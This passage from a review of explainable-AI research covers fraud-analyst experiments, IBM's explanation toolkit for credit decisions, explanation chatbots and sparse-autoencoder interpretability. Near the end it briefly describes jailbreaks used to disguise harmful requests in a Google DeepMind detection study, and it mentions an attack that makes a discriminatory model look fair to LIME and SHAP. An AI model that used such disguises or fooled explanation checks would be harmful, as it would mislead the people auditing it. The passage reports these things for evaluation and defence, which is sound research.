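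*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar gap in a puzzle task. Participants were about equally satisfied with placebo explanations and with explanations they could act on, but those who received actionable explanations scored significantly higher. Satisfaction ratings can therefore fail to reflect a real benefit, as well as suggest one that does not exist.

### Why the conclusions differed

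Neither experiment showed that explanations improved decisions compared with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues reported a gain in accuracy over the score, but it was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues incorrectly say that Jesus's group attributed a significant gain to explanations, and they call their own conclusion drastically different. The clearest reversal was in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the original experiment and raised it by nearly 6 in the repetition.

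The fraud rate can change the ranking even if the analysts behave the same way. The table below shows what the results would be for a sample with 15% fraud, using the error rates from Jesus's experiment and assuming that all orders have the same value.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy reported at 50% fraud | Accuracy recalculated at 15% | Regret recalculated at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 11.6% |
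| Data and score | 51% | 72% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 59% | 80% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 78% | 12.4% |
| With TreeSHAP | 60% | 79% | 11.5% |
| Nothing, and approved every order | 50% | 85% | 13.2% |

At 15% fraud, analysts are more accurate with any of the three explanation methods than with the data alone, because those who saw explanations declined fewer of the genuine orders that now make up most of the sample. Measured by regret, analysts do almost equally well with TreeSHAP, LIME and the data alone. The original finding that analysts did best with raw data therefore depended on both the artificial fraud rate and the choice of accuracy as the measure.

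The recalculation does not fully explain the difference, because even at 15% fraud the score makes the original analysts less accurate, whereas it made analysts more accurate in the repetition. Chance may account for some of this. Half of the 200 orders were genuine, so the rise in wrongly declined orders from 15.7% to 19.6% is only about four orders. Analysts may also behave differently when fraud is more common than they expect.

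### What three analysts can establish

Only three analysts were available for this system, so the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. They randomised the orders instead, and used a regression to adjust for differences between analysts and in order value. TreeSHAP still added about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter about 14. This is good evidence about these three analysts, but it does not show how another team would respond.

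The stages also came in a fixed order, with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so analysts may have changed with practice or fatigue. Within the last stage, TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful highlights. This could be why TreeSHAP was slower than the random features. Practice alone is less likely to explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again when the placebos appeared.

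The test also had limited power to detect harm. An arm of 500 orders contains about 75 fraudulent ones. Analysts caught 49% of fraudulent orders with the score and 39% with LIME, a difference of about eight orders. The share fell by the same amount with random features, so the cause could be the later stage of the experiment or the extra material on the screen. The experiment cannot rule out that explanations make analysts miss more fraud, or that they help slightly.

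All the results come from one retailer and one display. A different layout, or regular feedback on past decisions, might have helped analysts use the same scores better. The analysts mentioned the lack of feedback as a difference from their normal work.

### Evidence from other workplaces

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, six suggestions for changing a shift plan, with and without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". The staff accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Unlike the fraud analysts, they did not become more confident when given reasons. Their average confidence ratings were 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without.

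The reasons did change where people looked. In eye tracking, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule. That would be an advantage if the suggestions were good, but the staff may simply have checked less carefully. The comparison can't settle this because it measured acceptance and not the quality of the final plan.

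In other studies, people also approved of explanations without clear evidence that they worked better with them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared clinicians who saw a model's predictions of genetic conditions with others who also saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face. The clinicians found the support useful, but it had little effect on their overall diagnostic performance. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, healthcare professionals who treat heart disease praised SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their clinical experience. One admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that nurses who viewed SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations. Nobody tested whether the nurses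 understood them.

The main counterexample is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which describes two experiments, one with factory workers looking for defective products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a score or the same score with a heat map, which avoids the problem of a fixed order, and report that the heat maps improved performance. These tasks may also suit explanations better than fraud review does. A worker can look at the highlighted part of a product and see whether it is damaged, whereas a fraud analyst who sees that the time since the last purchase raised the risk still has to decide whether the purchase was genuine.

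### Whether a tailored method would do better

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop explanation methods for specific uses instead of general-purpose ones. Their experiment supports the case against general-purpose methods, since three popular ones did not help with this task. But they did not test a tailored method, so the results are equally consistent with explanations adding little to fraud review. The analysts already had the full transaction data, and an explanation of an uncertain score may mostly list features with opposing effects on that score.

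The dermatology experiment described earlier is some of the best evidence for tailoring, because accuracy improved with explanations based on features that dermatologists already look for. However, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the same people diagnosed the same 16 images in two phases, always with the explanations in the second. Some of the improvement could come from seeing the images again, and there was no placebo explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an earlier dataset from expert dermatologists and found that advice with explanations was no better than advice alone, but combining independent human and AI judgments raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

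The fraud analysts wanted to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to use the explanations to make relevant information more prominent and save time. Neither request necessarily requires a new explanation algorithm. A developer could use TreeSHAP scores to rearrange the screen, or to find past orders with similar scores and show how they turned out. The developer would then be tailoring the software around a general method.

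A language model could also explain each case in ordinary prose. But *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that explained why it departed from a fraud model's output, and found that coherent rationales created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgment. More readable explanations could therefore widen the gap between confidence and performance.

Before building anything new, a retailer could estimate how much an explanation might help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring how much an explanation could add to what people can do without it, and recommends a pilot without explanations to find out what information people fail to use. The paper also reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text, in which LIME heat maps improved people's decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. If a tailored display reduced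 regret in fraud review, the retailer would still need to test a placebo version to know whether the explanation was responsible.

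## Credit decisions: choosing from a toolkit for each user

After the fraud experiments, Amarasinghe and colleagues called for explanation methods built for specific uses. IBM had already tried the less laborious approach of keeping a catalogue of general methods and reusing a rule for choosing among them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that launched with eight methods and two measures of explanation quality. Developers carry the whole catalogue from one application to the next, so no single method has to suit everyone.

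Most earlier toolkits were narrower than IBM's. Alibi, for example, mainly explained single predictions, and tf-explain and iNNvestigate mainly explained image networks. IBM's toolkit also included methods for describing a dataset and for training readable models.

### How the taxonomy leads to a method

The rule for choosing is a small decision tree. Someone, usually a data scientist acting for the eventual user, answers these questions in order:

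1. Is one fixed explanation enough, or does the user need to ask follow-up questions?
2. Does the user want to understand the data or the model?
3. Is the question about one prediction or about the model as a whole?
4. Is the model readable, does it supply its own reasons, or does it need a post hoc explanation?
5. Should the explanation consist of features, similar cases, a surrogate model or a picture of the model's internals?

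A loan officer who wants to compare an applicant with earlier ones would answer the tree's questions with "fixed", "model", "one prediction", "post hoc" and "similar cases". These answers lead to a method called ProtoDash. Three branches of the tree had no method in 2019, including the entire branch for follow-up questions.

The tree is too coarse for some choices between methods. It puts LIME, SHAP, image heat maps and counterfactuals on the same branch because each explains one prediction in terms of features. But a Shapley value and a counterfactual can answer different questions about the same refused loan, as in the AND and OR models.

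*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes training a financial institution's data scientists, who wanted answers to four questions. By then the toolkit had ten methods, including LIME and SHAP.

| Question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Which features matter most in general? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What small change would alter this decision? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
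| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

The researchers acknowledge that the toolkit inspired some of the questions, so the good fit between questions and methods is weak evidence that the catalogue covers what users would ask on their own.

IBM's case studies offer some evidence that the choice of method matters. A semiconductor manufacturer's engineers wanted a decision tree, so IBM used ProfWeight, which uses a neural network to determine which training cases a simpler model should focus on. The engineers then controlled some of the most important process settings more tightly, and 1.3% more wafers (the discs that chips are cut from) met the specification. At another company, experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for a method similar to LIME. IBM reported these results itself, and the studies had no control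 groups. The experts also judged only whether the explanations were reasonable, not whether they matched the model.

### One credit model, three users

IBM's main demonstration uses data from FICO, the company behind the most common American credit score. The records describe people who applied for a line of credit secured on their home, and the model predicts whether they will repay.

The data scientist wants to understand the whole model. BRCG, one of the methods for this, learns a short list of rules by minimising approximately

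share of wrong predictions + Σ (λ₀ + λ₁ × number of conditions in the rule)

where the sum runs over the rules in the list. There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the algorithm starts with a few and repeatedly adds rules that would improve the result. If λ₀ and λ₁ are both 0.001, two rules with three conditions each cost 0.008, and one rule with one condition costs 0.002. The longer list wins only if it reduces errors by more than 0.6 percentage points. GLRM, the method that IBM's demonstration gives to the data scientist, instead adds up weighted rules into a score.

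An invented example of BRCG's output is to predict repayment if either of these rules holds:

- The risk score is at least 75, card balances are below half the limit, and no payment has been over 60 days late.
- The risk score is at least 65, at least 25 accounts are in good standing, and there were no credit applications in the past six months.

IBM entered a real rule list of this size in a FICO competition. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, and it won first place. The judges scored entries by how accurately and quickly data scientists could predict a model's output from its explanations. IBM's rules were the model itself, whereas a bank that fits rules to an existing network gets a surrogate, which Rudin argues must be wrong somewhere.

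The loan officer wants to check the recommendation for one applicant. ProtoDash selects a few past customers and gives each a weight. This is part of IBM's sample output for an applicant called Robert.

| Customer | Outcome | Similarity to Robert, from 0 to 1 | External risk score | Months since oldest account opened | Share of card limits in use | Months since last credit inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
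| Robert | – | – | 78 | 82 | 21% | 0 |
| James | Defaulted | 0.690 | 71 | 95 | 17% | 0 |
| Danielle | Defaulted | 0.114 | 72 | 166 | 16% | 0 |
| Franklin | Defaulted | 0.108 | 69 | 193 | 85% | 0 |

In the demonstration, the officer notices that all four people had a credit inquiry within the past month and refuses Robert for now. This is questionable because only James is much like Robert. ProtoDash also picks its examples only from customers whose repayment record matches the model's prediction. If the model predicts default, the officer sees only people who defaulted, even if most customers like Robert repaid, so the table can't help the officer find out that the prediction is wrong.

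The toolkit highlights the features on which two customers match, using

match = exp(−|difference| / σ)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation. If σ is 10 for the risk score, Robert and James have a match of exp(−0.7), or 0.50. The formula uses only the customers' data, so the model may have ignored a feature with a perfect match. The recent inquiry may have had no effect on Robert's prediction.

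A refused applicant wants to know what to change. The contrastive explanations method (CEM) finds the smallest set of values that would have been enough for the same decision, and the smallest addition that would have changed it. In an invented example, the applicant would have qualified if his accounts had averaged 60 months old instead of 45 and he had held 25 accounts in good standing instead of 21.

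As Arya and colleagues define it, the second answer only adds features or increases their values. Paying off a card reduces a balance, so a developer would have to recode the balance as something that increases, such as unused credit. An applicant can make existing accounts older only by waiting. Someone at the bank has to decide which changes are realistic, because the decision tree does not cover this.

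### What the law requires after a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B gives refused applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot tell them only that they failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If Robert's lender cited the recent inquiry only because it appeared in all four rows, that reason might not accurately describe what the model scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would change the decision.

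Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can find the main reasons in either of two ways. It can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
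|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Credit history | 30 | 35 | 45 |

Income is the main reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, with a gap of 15 points, but credit history is the main reason when the comparison is with those who just passed. The American rules let the lender choose the comparison group, which is the same choice an analyst makes when selecting background data for SHAP.

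In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the explanation of automated credit decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that such customers have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the customer's right.

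The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual, while Regulation B requires the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant loses 50 points for low income and 5 for high debt, and misses the pass mark by 3. The applicant could qualify by paying off some debt, but income is the main reason for the low score. The same person might need different explanations in Vienna and Chicago, so a lender can't choose the method knowing only that the user is a refused applicant.

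### Choosing by experiment

IBM's researchers matched users to methods by judgment. Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal, a table of real tasks and explanation methods, would base the choice on data. If two hidden factors account for most of the results, then

benefit of a method for a task ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

where a₁ and a₂ describe the task, and b₁ and b₂ describe the method. With 100 tasks and 20 methods, the table has 2,000 cells, but the formula needs only 240 numbers. Researchers could in principle estimate them from a fraction of the experiments.

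Suppose earlier experiments gave similar cases the values (4, 1), rules (1, 4) and counterfactuals (5, 0). In a new task, similar cases improve accuracy by 9 points and rules by 6. Solving 4a + b = 9 and a + 4b = 6 gives the task the values (2, 1), so the formula predicts that counterfactuals would improve accuracy by 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10 points. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the factors for methods might include the basic units of an explanation, such as pixels or concepts, and the number of units it contains.

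This would be difficult because accuracy with TreeSHAP differed by 22 points between the two fraud experiments. If the fraud rate or the order of the stages can change a result that much, the table needs either many more rows or many repeated experiments. Otherwise, the hidden factors may reflect incidental details of the experiments rather than differences between tasks.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a cheaper first step. They replace the human user with a machine-learning model. For the question of whether more income would raise an applicant's score, a lender could proceed as follows:

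1. Compute the explanation for each of many applicants.
2. Raise each applicant's income and run the credit model again to find the right answer.
3. Train the simulated user to predict that answer from the explanation.
4. Test the simulated user on new applicants.

If the simulated user does no better than guessing, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and the lender can reject it without recruiting people to test it. Bilodeau's theorem implies that SHAP scores must produce this result for some credit models. Chen's group tried the approach on three uses (predicting a model's output, judging the effect of a change and finding bugs) and reported that it identified which explanations would help people.

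The simulated user's success with an explanation is less informative than its failure, because it learns from many examples with the correct answers, while a loan applicant may see one explanation and misread it. Chen and colleagues therefore intend the simulation for choosing which explanations to test with people.

### Learning explanations from each domain's users

Another way to adapt explanations to each domain is to keep the same algorithm and change the training data. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) introduced TED, which learns from cases labelled with both the correct output and an explanation. For credit, these might be past applications that loan officers marked "refused, too much debt" or "refused, short credit history". TED then learns to give both a decision and a reason for each new applicant.

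The simplest version treats every combination of output and reason as a separate class, so it works with any classification algorithm. The researchers demonstrated it on noughts and crosses, where nine possible moves and four reasons, such as winning or blocking the opponent, give 36 classes. A small network was right 96.53% of the time when it predicted only moves, and 96.31% of the time when it also predicted the reason.

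Another version trains the network to place cases close together if they have similar outputs and similar explanations. It then predicts the output and explanation for a new case from its nearest neighbours. Codella and colleagues tested it on photographs rated for beauty, using 11 ratings of related qualities as the explanations. With beauty scores sorted into three bands, its accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 41.4% for an ordinary network. The explanations contributed little of that gain, because training the network to group photographs by beauty score alone achieved 51.1%.

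TED is most attractive when people can't understand the inputs. In one experiment, the inputs were about 5,000 chemical measurements of a molecule, and the output was how pleasant it smells. A list of influential bond angles would mean little to most people, whereas TED predicts that the molecule smells musky or burnt.

The evidence does not yet show that TED works with reasons that users supply, because none of the four datasets contained any. For skin lesions, the "explanations" were 47 groups of similar images sorted by a non-expert, and the best version of TED chose the right group less than half the time. For IBM's toolkit, Arya and colleagues generated an artificial dataset of 10,000 employees and used 25 rules to decide who was likely to leave and why.

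A more basic problem, which Codella and colleagues acknowledge, is that TED reproduces people's reasoning and does not examine the model's. A network could refuse applicants because of where they live and still give "too much debt" as the reason, if loan officers usually gave that reason for similar people. TED would learn to give that reason even if the officers had used it as a pretext. The reason might satisfy the applicant and match the training data perfectly, but a lender could not rely on it as an accurate account of the factors the network scored.

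### Language models that choose the explanation

Large language models could fill the empty branch for follow-up questions in IBM's taxonomy. A user can type a question, and the language model selects a method from the catalogue and puts the result into words. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Explainability in Context*, with a language model on top of existing explanation methods.

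In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses an explanation method to suit each question, and tested it with data on diabetes. A language model first converts the question into logical conditions and a type of explanation. The software then looks up a suitable method in a structured catalogue and runs it. The choices include SHAP, ProtoDash, a rule learner and a counterfactual method. Another language model writes the answer from the results.

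In the first step, the language model chose the correct type of explanation for 27 of 53 test questions. It missed all five contrastive questions, which ask why one result occurred instead of another, and 13 of the 14 that called for similar cases. A wrong choice sends the question to an unsuitable method, and the mistake may not be visible in the final text.

Choosing the right method may not be enough either. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) used the same FICO data as IBM, presented as applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of one applicant's score: a chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the score changes as one feature varies. The researchers consider the following questions answerable from each explanation.

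| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest effect? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would raise the score to 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but they also drew conclusions it did not support. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine tried to judge importance from the ICE curves. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct this. One person ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to match, and took this as confirmation that the curves measured importance. A chatbot that answered questions with another explanation also often failed to correct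 the original mistake.

The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question and then supplies one that can. They tested it with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

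| What participants had during practice | SHAP | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

This is good evidence that guidance helps people understand explanations. Accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so the guidance did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, participants with the full chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot. The evidence that extra explanations are insufficient without a statement of the limits comes only from the nine interviews, because no group in the online study received that combination. The study also did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

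During practice, 77.5% of the participants' questions went beyond the explanation on the screen. A language model counted these questions, and the requirement to ask ten questions may have raised the figure. The result is still evidence against choosing one method in advance for each type of user, as IBM's credit demonstration does. Applicants may want to know how to qualify, but they also ask why they were refused and how the model treats other people.

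### Inherited faults and fluent wording

Xuan and colleagues wrote the chatbot a description of each method's purpose, workings and limits. These descriptions correctly prevent the chatbot from using SHAP scores to say whether a higher income would help. But they cannot make a method more accurate, and they can contain mistakes. In the interviews, the researchers treated ICE as able to show what an applicant should change, even when participants added up the effects of several changes. In the OR model, the ICE curves for debt and credit history are both flat for an applicant with high debt and a short history. The applicant would conclude that nothing helps, although fixing both would secure the loan.

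The toolkit also includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, which are vulnerable to an attack by Slack and colleagues that makes a discriminatory model look fair. The toolkit's faithfulness measure doesn't remove this weakness. It checks how closely a method's scores correlate with occlusion scores, so it depends on the choice of baseline and favours methods that resemble occlusion.

Language models can add errors while making an explanation easier to read. The 70% faithfulness for model explanations in Chari and colleagues' abstract refers to the SHAP scores. The text that users read scored 25% on a separate measure of whether its statements are supported by the material given to the language model.

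In their worked example, the question is about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index of 18, for whom the model predicted diabetes. The answer quotes a rule that contradicts this, since it predicts no diabetes for anyone with an index of 32.25 or less. Yet the answer describes the rules as a clear guideline that helps users make informed judgments. It also omits the fact that everyone in the dataset was a woman.

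Twenty students and researchers who work with AI rated the system. For each type of explanation, more than 90% gave a neutral or better rating, but only a third did so for the statement that they were confident in the system.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that explanations for practitioners should put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate. They intend this to complement existing methods, and they recognise that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem. Medical reasons for a dose may well help a nurse more than SHAP scores. When a lender refuses a loan, however, Regulation B rules out giving a plausible reason that the lender did not use.

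Software could catch some of these errors by applying the quoted rule to the patient and comparing the result with the model's prediction, or by making the suggested change to a loan application and running the model again. These checks would not have helped Robert's loan officer. Every customer in the table was real and the numbers could all have been correct, but the officer needed to see the similar customers who had repaid.

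## Sparse autoencoders: one way of reading many kinds of network

LIME, SHAP and most of the other methods described so far relate a network's output to its input. If a loan model infers that an applicant is about to retire, a score for each column of the application may not reveal this, because no single column contains that fact. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such concepts in the network's activations. Deep networks compute long lists of activations whatever data they process, so researchers have used SAEs on models of language, proteins, images and chess.

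Reading the activations one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

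An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It converts a list of activations x into a list of features z, which is usually much longer, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the numbers in W and b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The usual training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

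The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero, on the assumption that a sentence or picture contains only a few of the concepts in a large dataset. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features.

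Suppose a network has two neurons and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder computes

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)

z₃ = max(0, 5x₁/3 + 5x₂/4 − 5)

| Text | Activations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| About dogs | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| In French | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Legal contract | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) |

The first neuron has the value 3 for both dogs and contracts, but each feature is active for only one kind of text. The contract is reconstructed exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5. The first two features could also rebuild (3, 4), with values of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 0.7.

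A lower loss doesn't guarantee a correct description. If the network adds the two patterns together for a French text about dogs, the activations are again (3, 4), and the SAE treats the text as a contract. Real networks have thousands of neurons, which give them more room to keep patterns apart, but training still favours short descriptions over longer ones that may be correct. Researchers usually can't check which description is correct, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses.

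### How features get their names

Training produces features without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the usual way to name them for text. A language model reads texts where a feature is strong and texts where it is weak, and proposes a concept shared by the first group as its name. To test the name, a language model marks which texts contain the concept, and the researchers compare its answers with the feature's values.

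A feature's automatic label can be wrong even if the feature is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

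Average scores for how well features are named can also mislead. An SAE might have thousands of easily named features for rare word pairs, and a few uninterpretable features that are active on almost every text and account for most of the reconstruction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it is active (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025).

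### From language models to proteins and images

In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham reported that SAEs could extract interpretable features from small language models, such as ones for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company manipulated this feature to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers.

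Simon and Zou applied the method to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, in *InterPLM* (2024). They compared the features with known protein annotations and found many coherent features that matched no annotation. They used a language model to suggest descriptions for these. They also used features to fill gaps in protein databases and to steer the model towards particular kinds of sequence. A description of an unknown protein feature is harder to trust than one of a text feature, because most people can't tell from the sequences whether the description fits.

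For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) adapted Anthropic's SAE to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words in the same way. It could therefore name each feature from a large vocabulary, using CLIP's representations of the words. The SAE needed no labelled pictures, but naming the features requires a model like CLIP.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a second approach, for models that combine an image network with a language model. The researchers give the model a blank white image, turn up ("steer") one feature inside the image network, and have the language model describe the image. The usual approach is to look at the pictures that activate a feature most, but the explanation can then include anything those pictures have in common. Steering avoids this problem, although someone still has to choose a neutral image, just as someone has to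 choose a baseline for occlusion.

| Network | What researchers reused | What the domain supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Encoder, decoder and sparsity | Texts, and a language model to name features |
| Protein model | The same | Protein sequences, database annotations and a language model for unfamiliar features |
| Image model | The same | Pictures, and either a vocabulary linked to pictures or a language model that can describe them |

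The equations carry over well to new networks, but each network needs its own trained SAE, and usually so does each layer. A change of data can matter even within one model. Smith and colleagues got better results on conversations when they took SAEs trained on general text and trained them further on chat data. Some questions also require a different unit of analysis. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) analyses sequences of positions, because a plan does not show up in a single position.

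The features are also more useful in some domains than in others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE features did better than ordinary embeddings at matching formal mathematics written in Lean with its counterparts in three other proof languages. On seven programming languages, the gains were tiny or negative, and simple string comparison did better on all seven.

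### Detecting concepts with scarce or noisy data

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so several groups tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing, training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect a property of the text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

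For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. To avoid choosing a method by its test score, they picked the best one on validation data and then scored it on separate test data, once with SAEs among the options and once without.

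With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where a few meaningful features might prevent a classifier from learning accidents of the data. They tried four:

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- between 5% and 95% positive examples
- up to half the training labels flipped at random
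- test data of a different kind from the training data, such as a translation

SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. One feature illustrates why they did not help on translated text. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Some features do respond to more than one language, and Peng and colleagues reproduce examples in which a Byzantine Empire feature responds to English, French and Spanish.

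An apparent advantage for SAE probes shrank when the researchers improved the baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, it fell to 8.7%.

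SAEs did better with faulty labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature for ungrammatical text led the researchers to suspect the errors. Three language models then voted on a set of the sentences, and their vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. However, logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, so the problem could have been discovered without an SAE.

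### AxBench: detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. One task was to detect a concept in a text, and the other was to steer a model so that its answers included the concept. The simplest competitor, difference in means, takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

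w = mean(activations with concept) − mean(activations without concept)

The analyst detects the concept by taking the dot product of new activations with w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. With an SAE, the analyst steers the same way, using one feature's direction instead of w.

A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0.

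| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

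An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero on one of the three criteria, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered by SAEs got a zero on at least one. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked far better.

The detection result is less damaging. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor names caused much of the gap. The 500 concepts were automatic names for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A language model wrote the texts, and counting words was enough for an AUC of 0.914, so this is a weak test of how well any method detects subtle concepts. But poor names can't explain the steering failure, because better feature selection did not improve steering.

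### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith's group at Google DeepMind tried to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. The training set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They made others harmless by changing the task, such as by asking how many words the request contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a final test with different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

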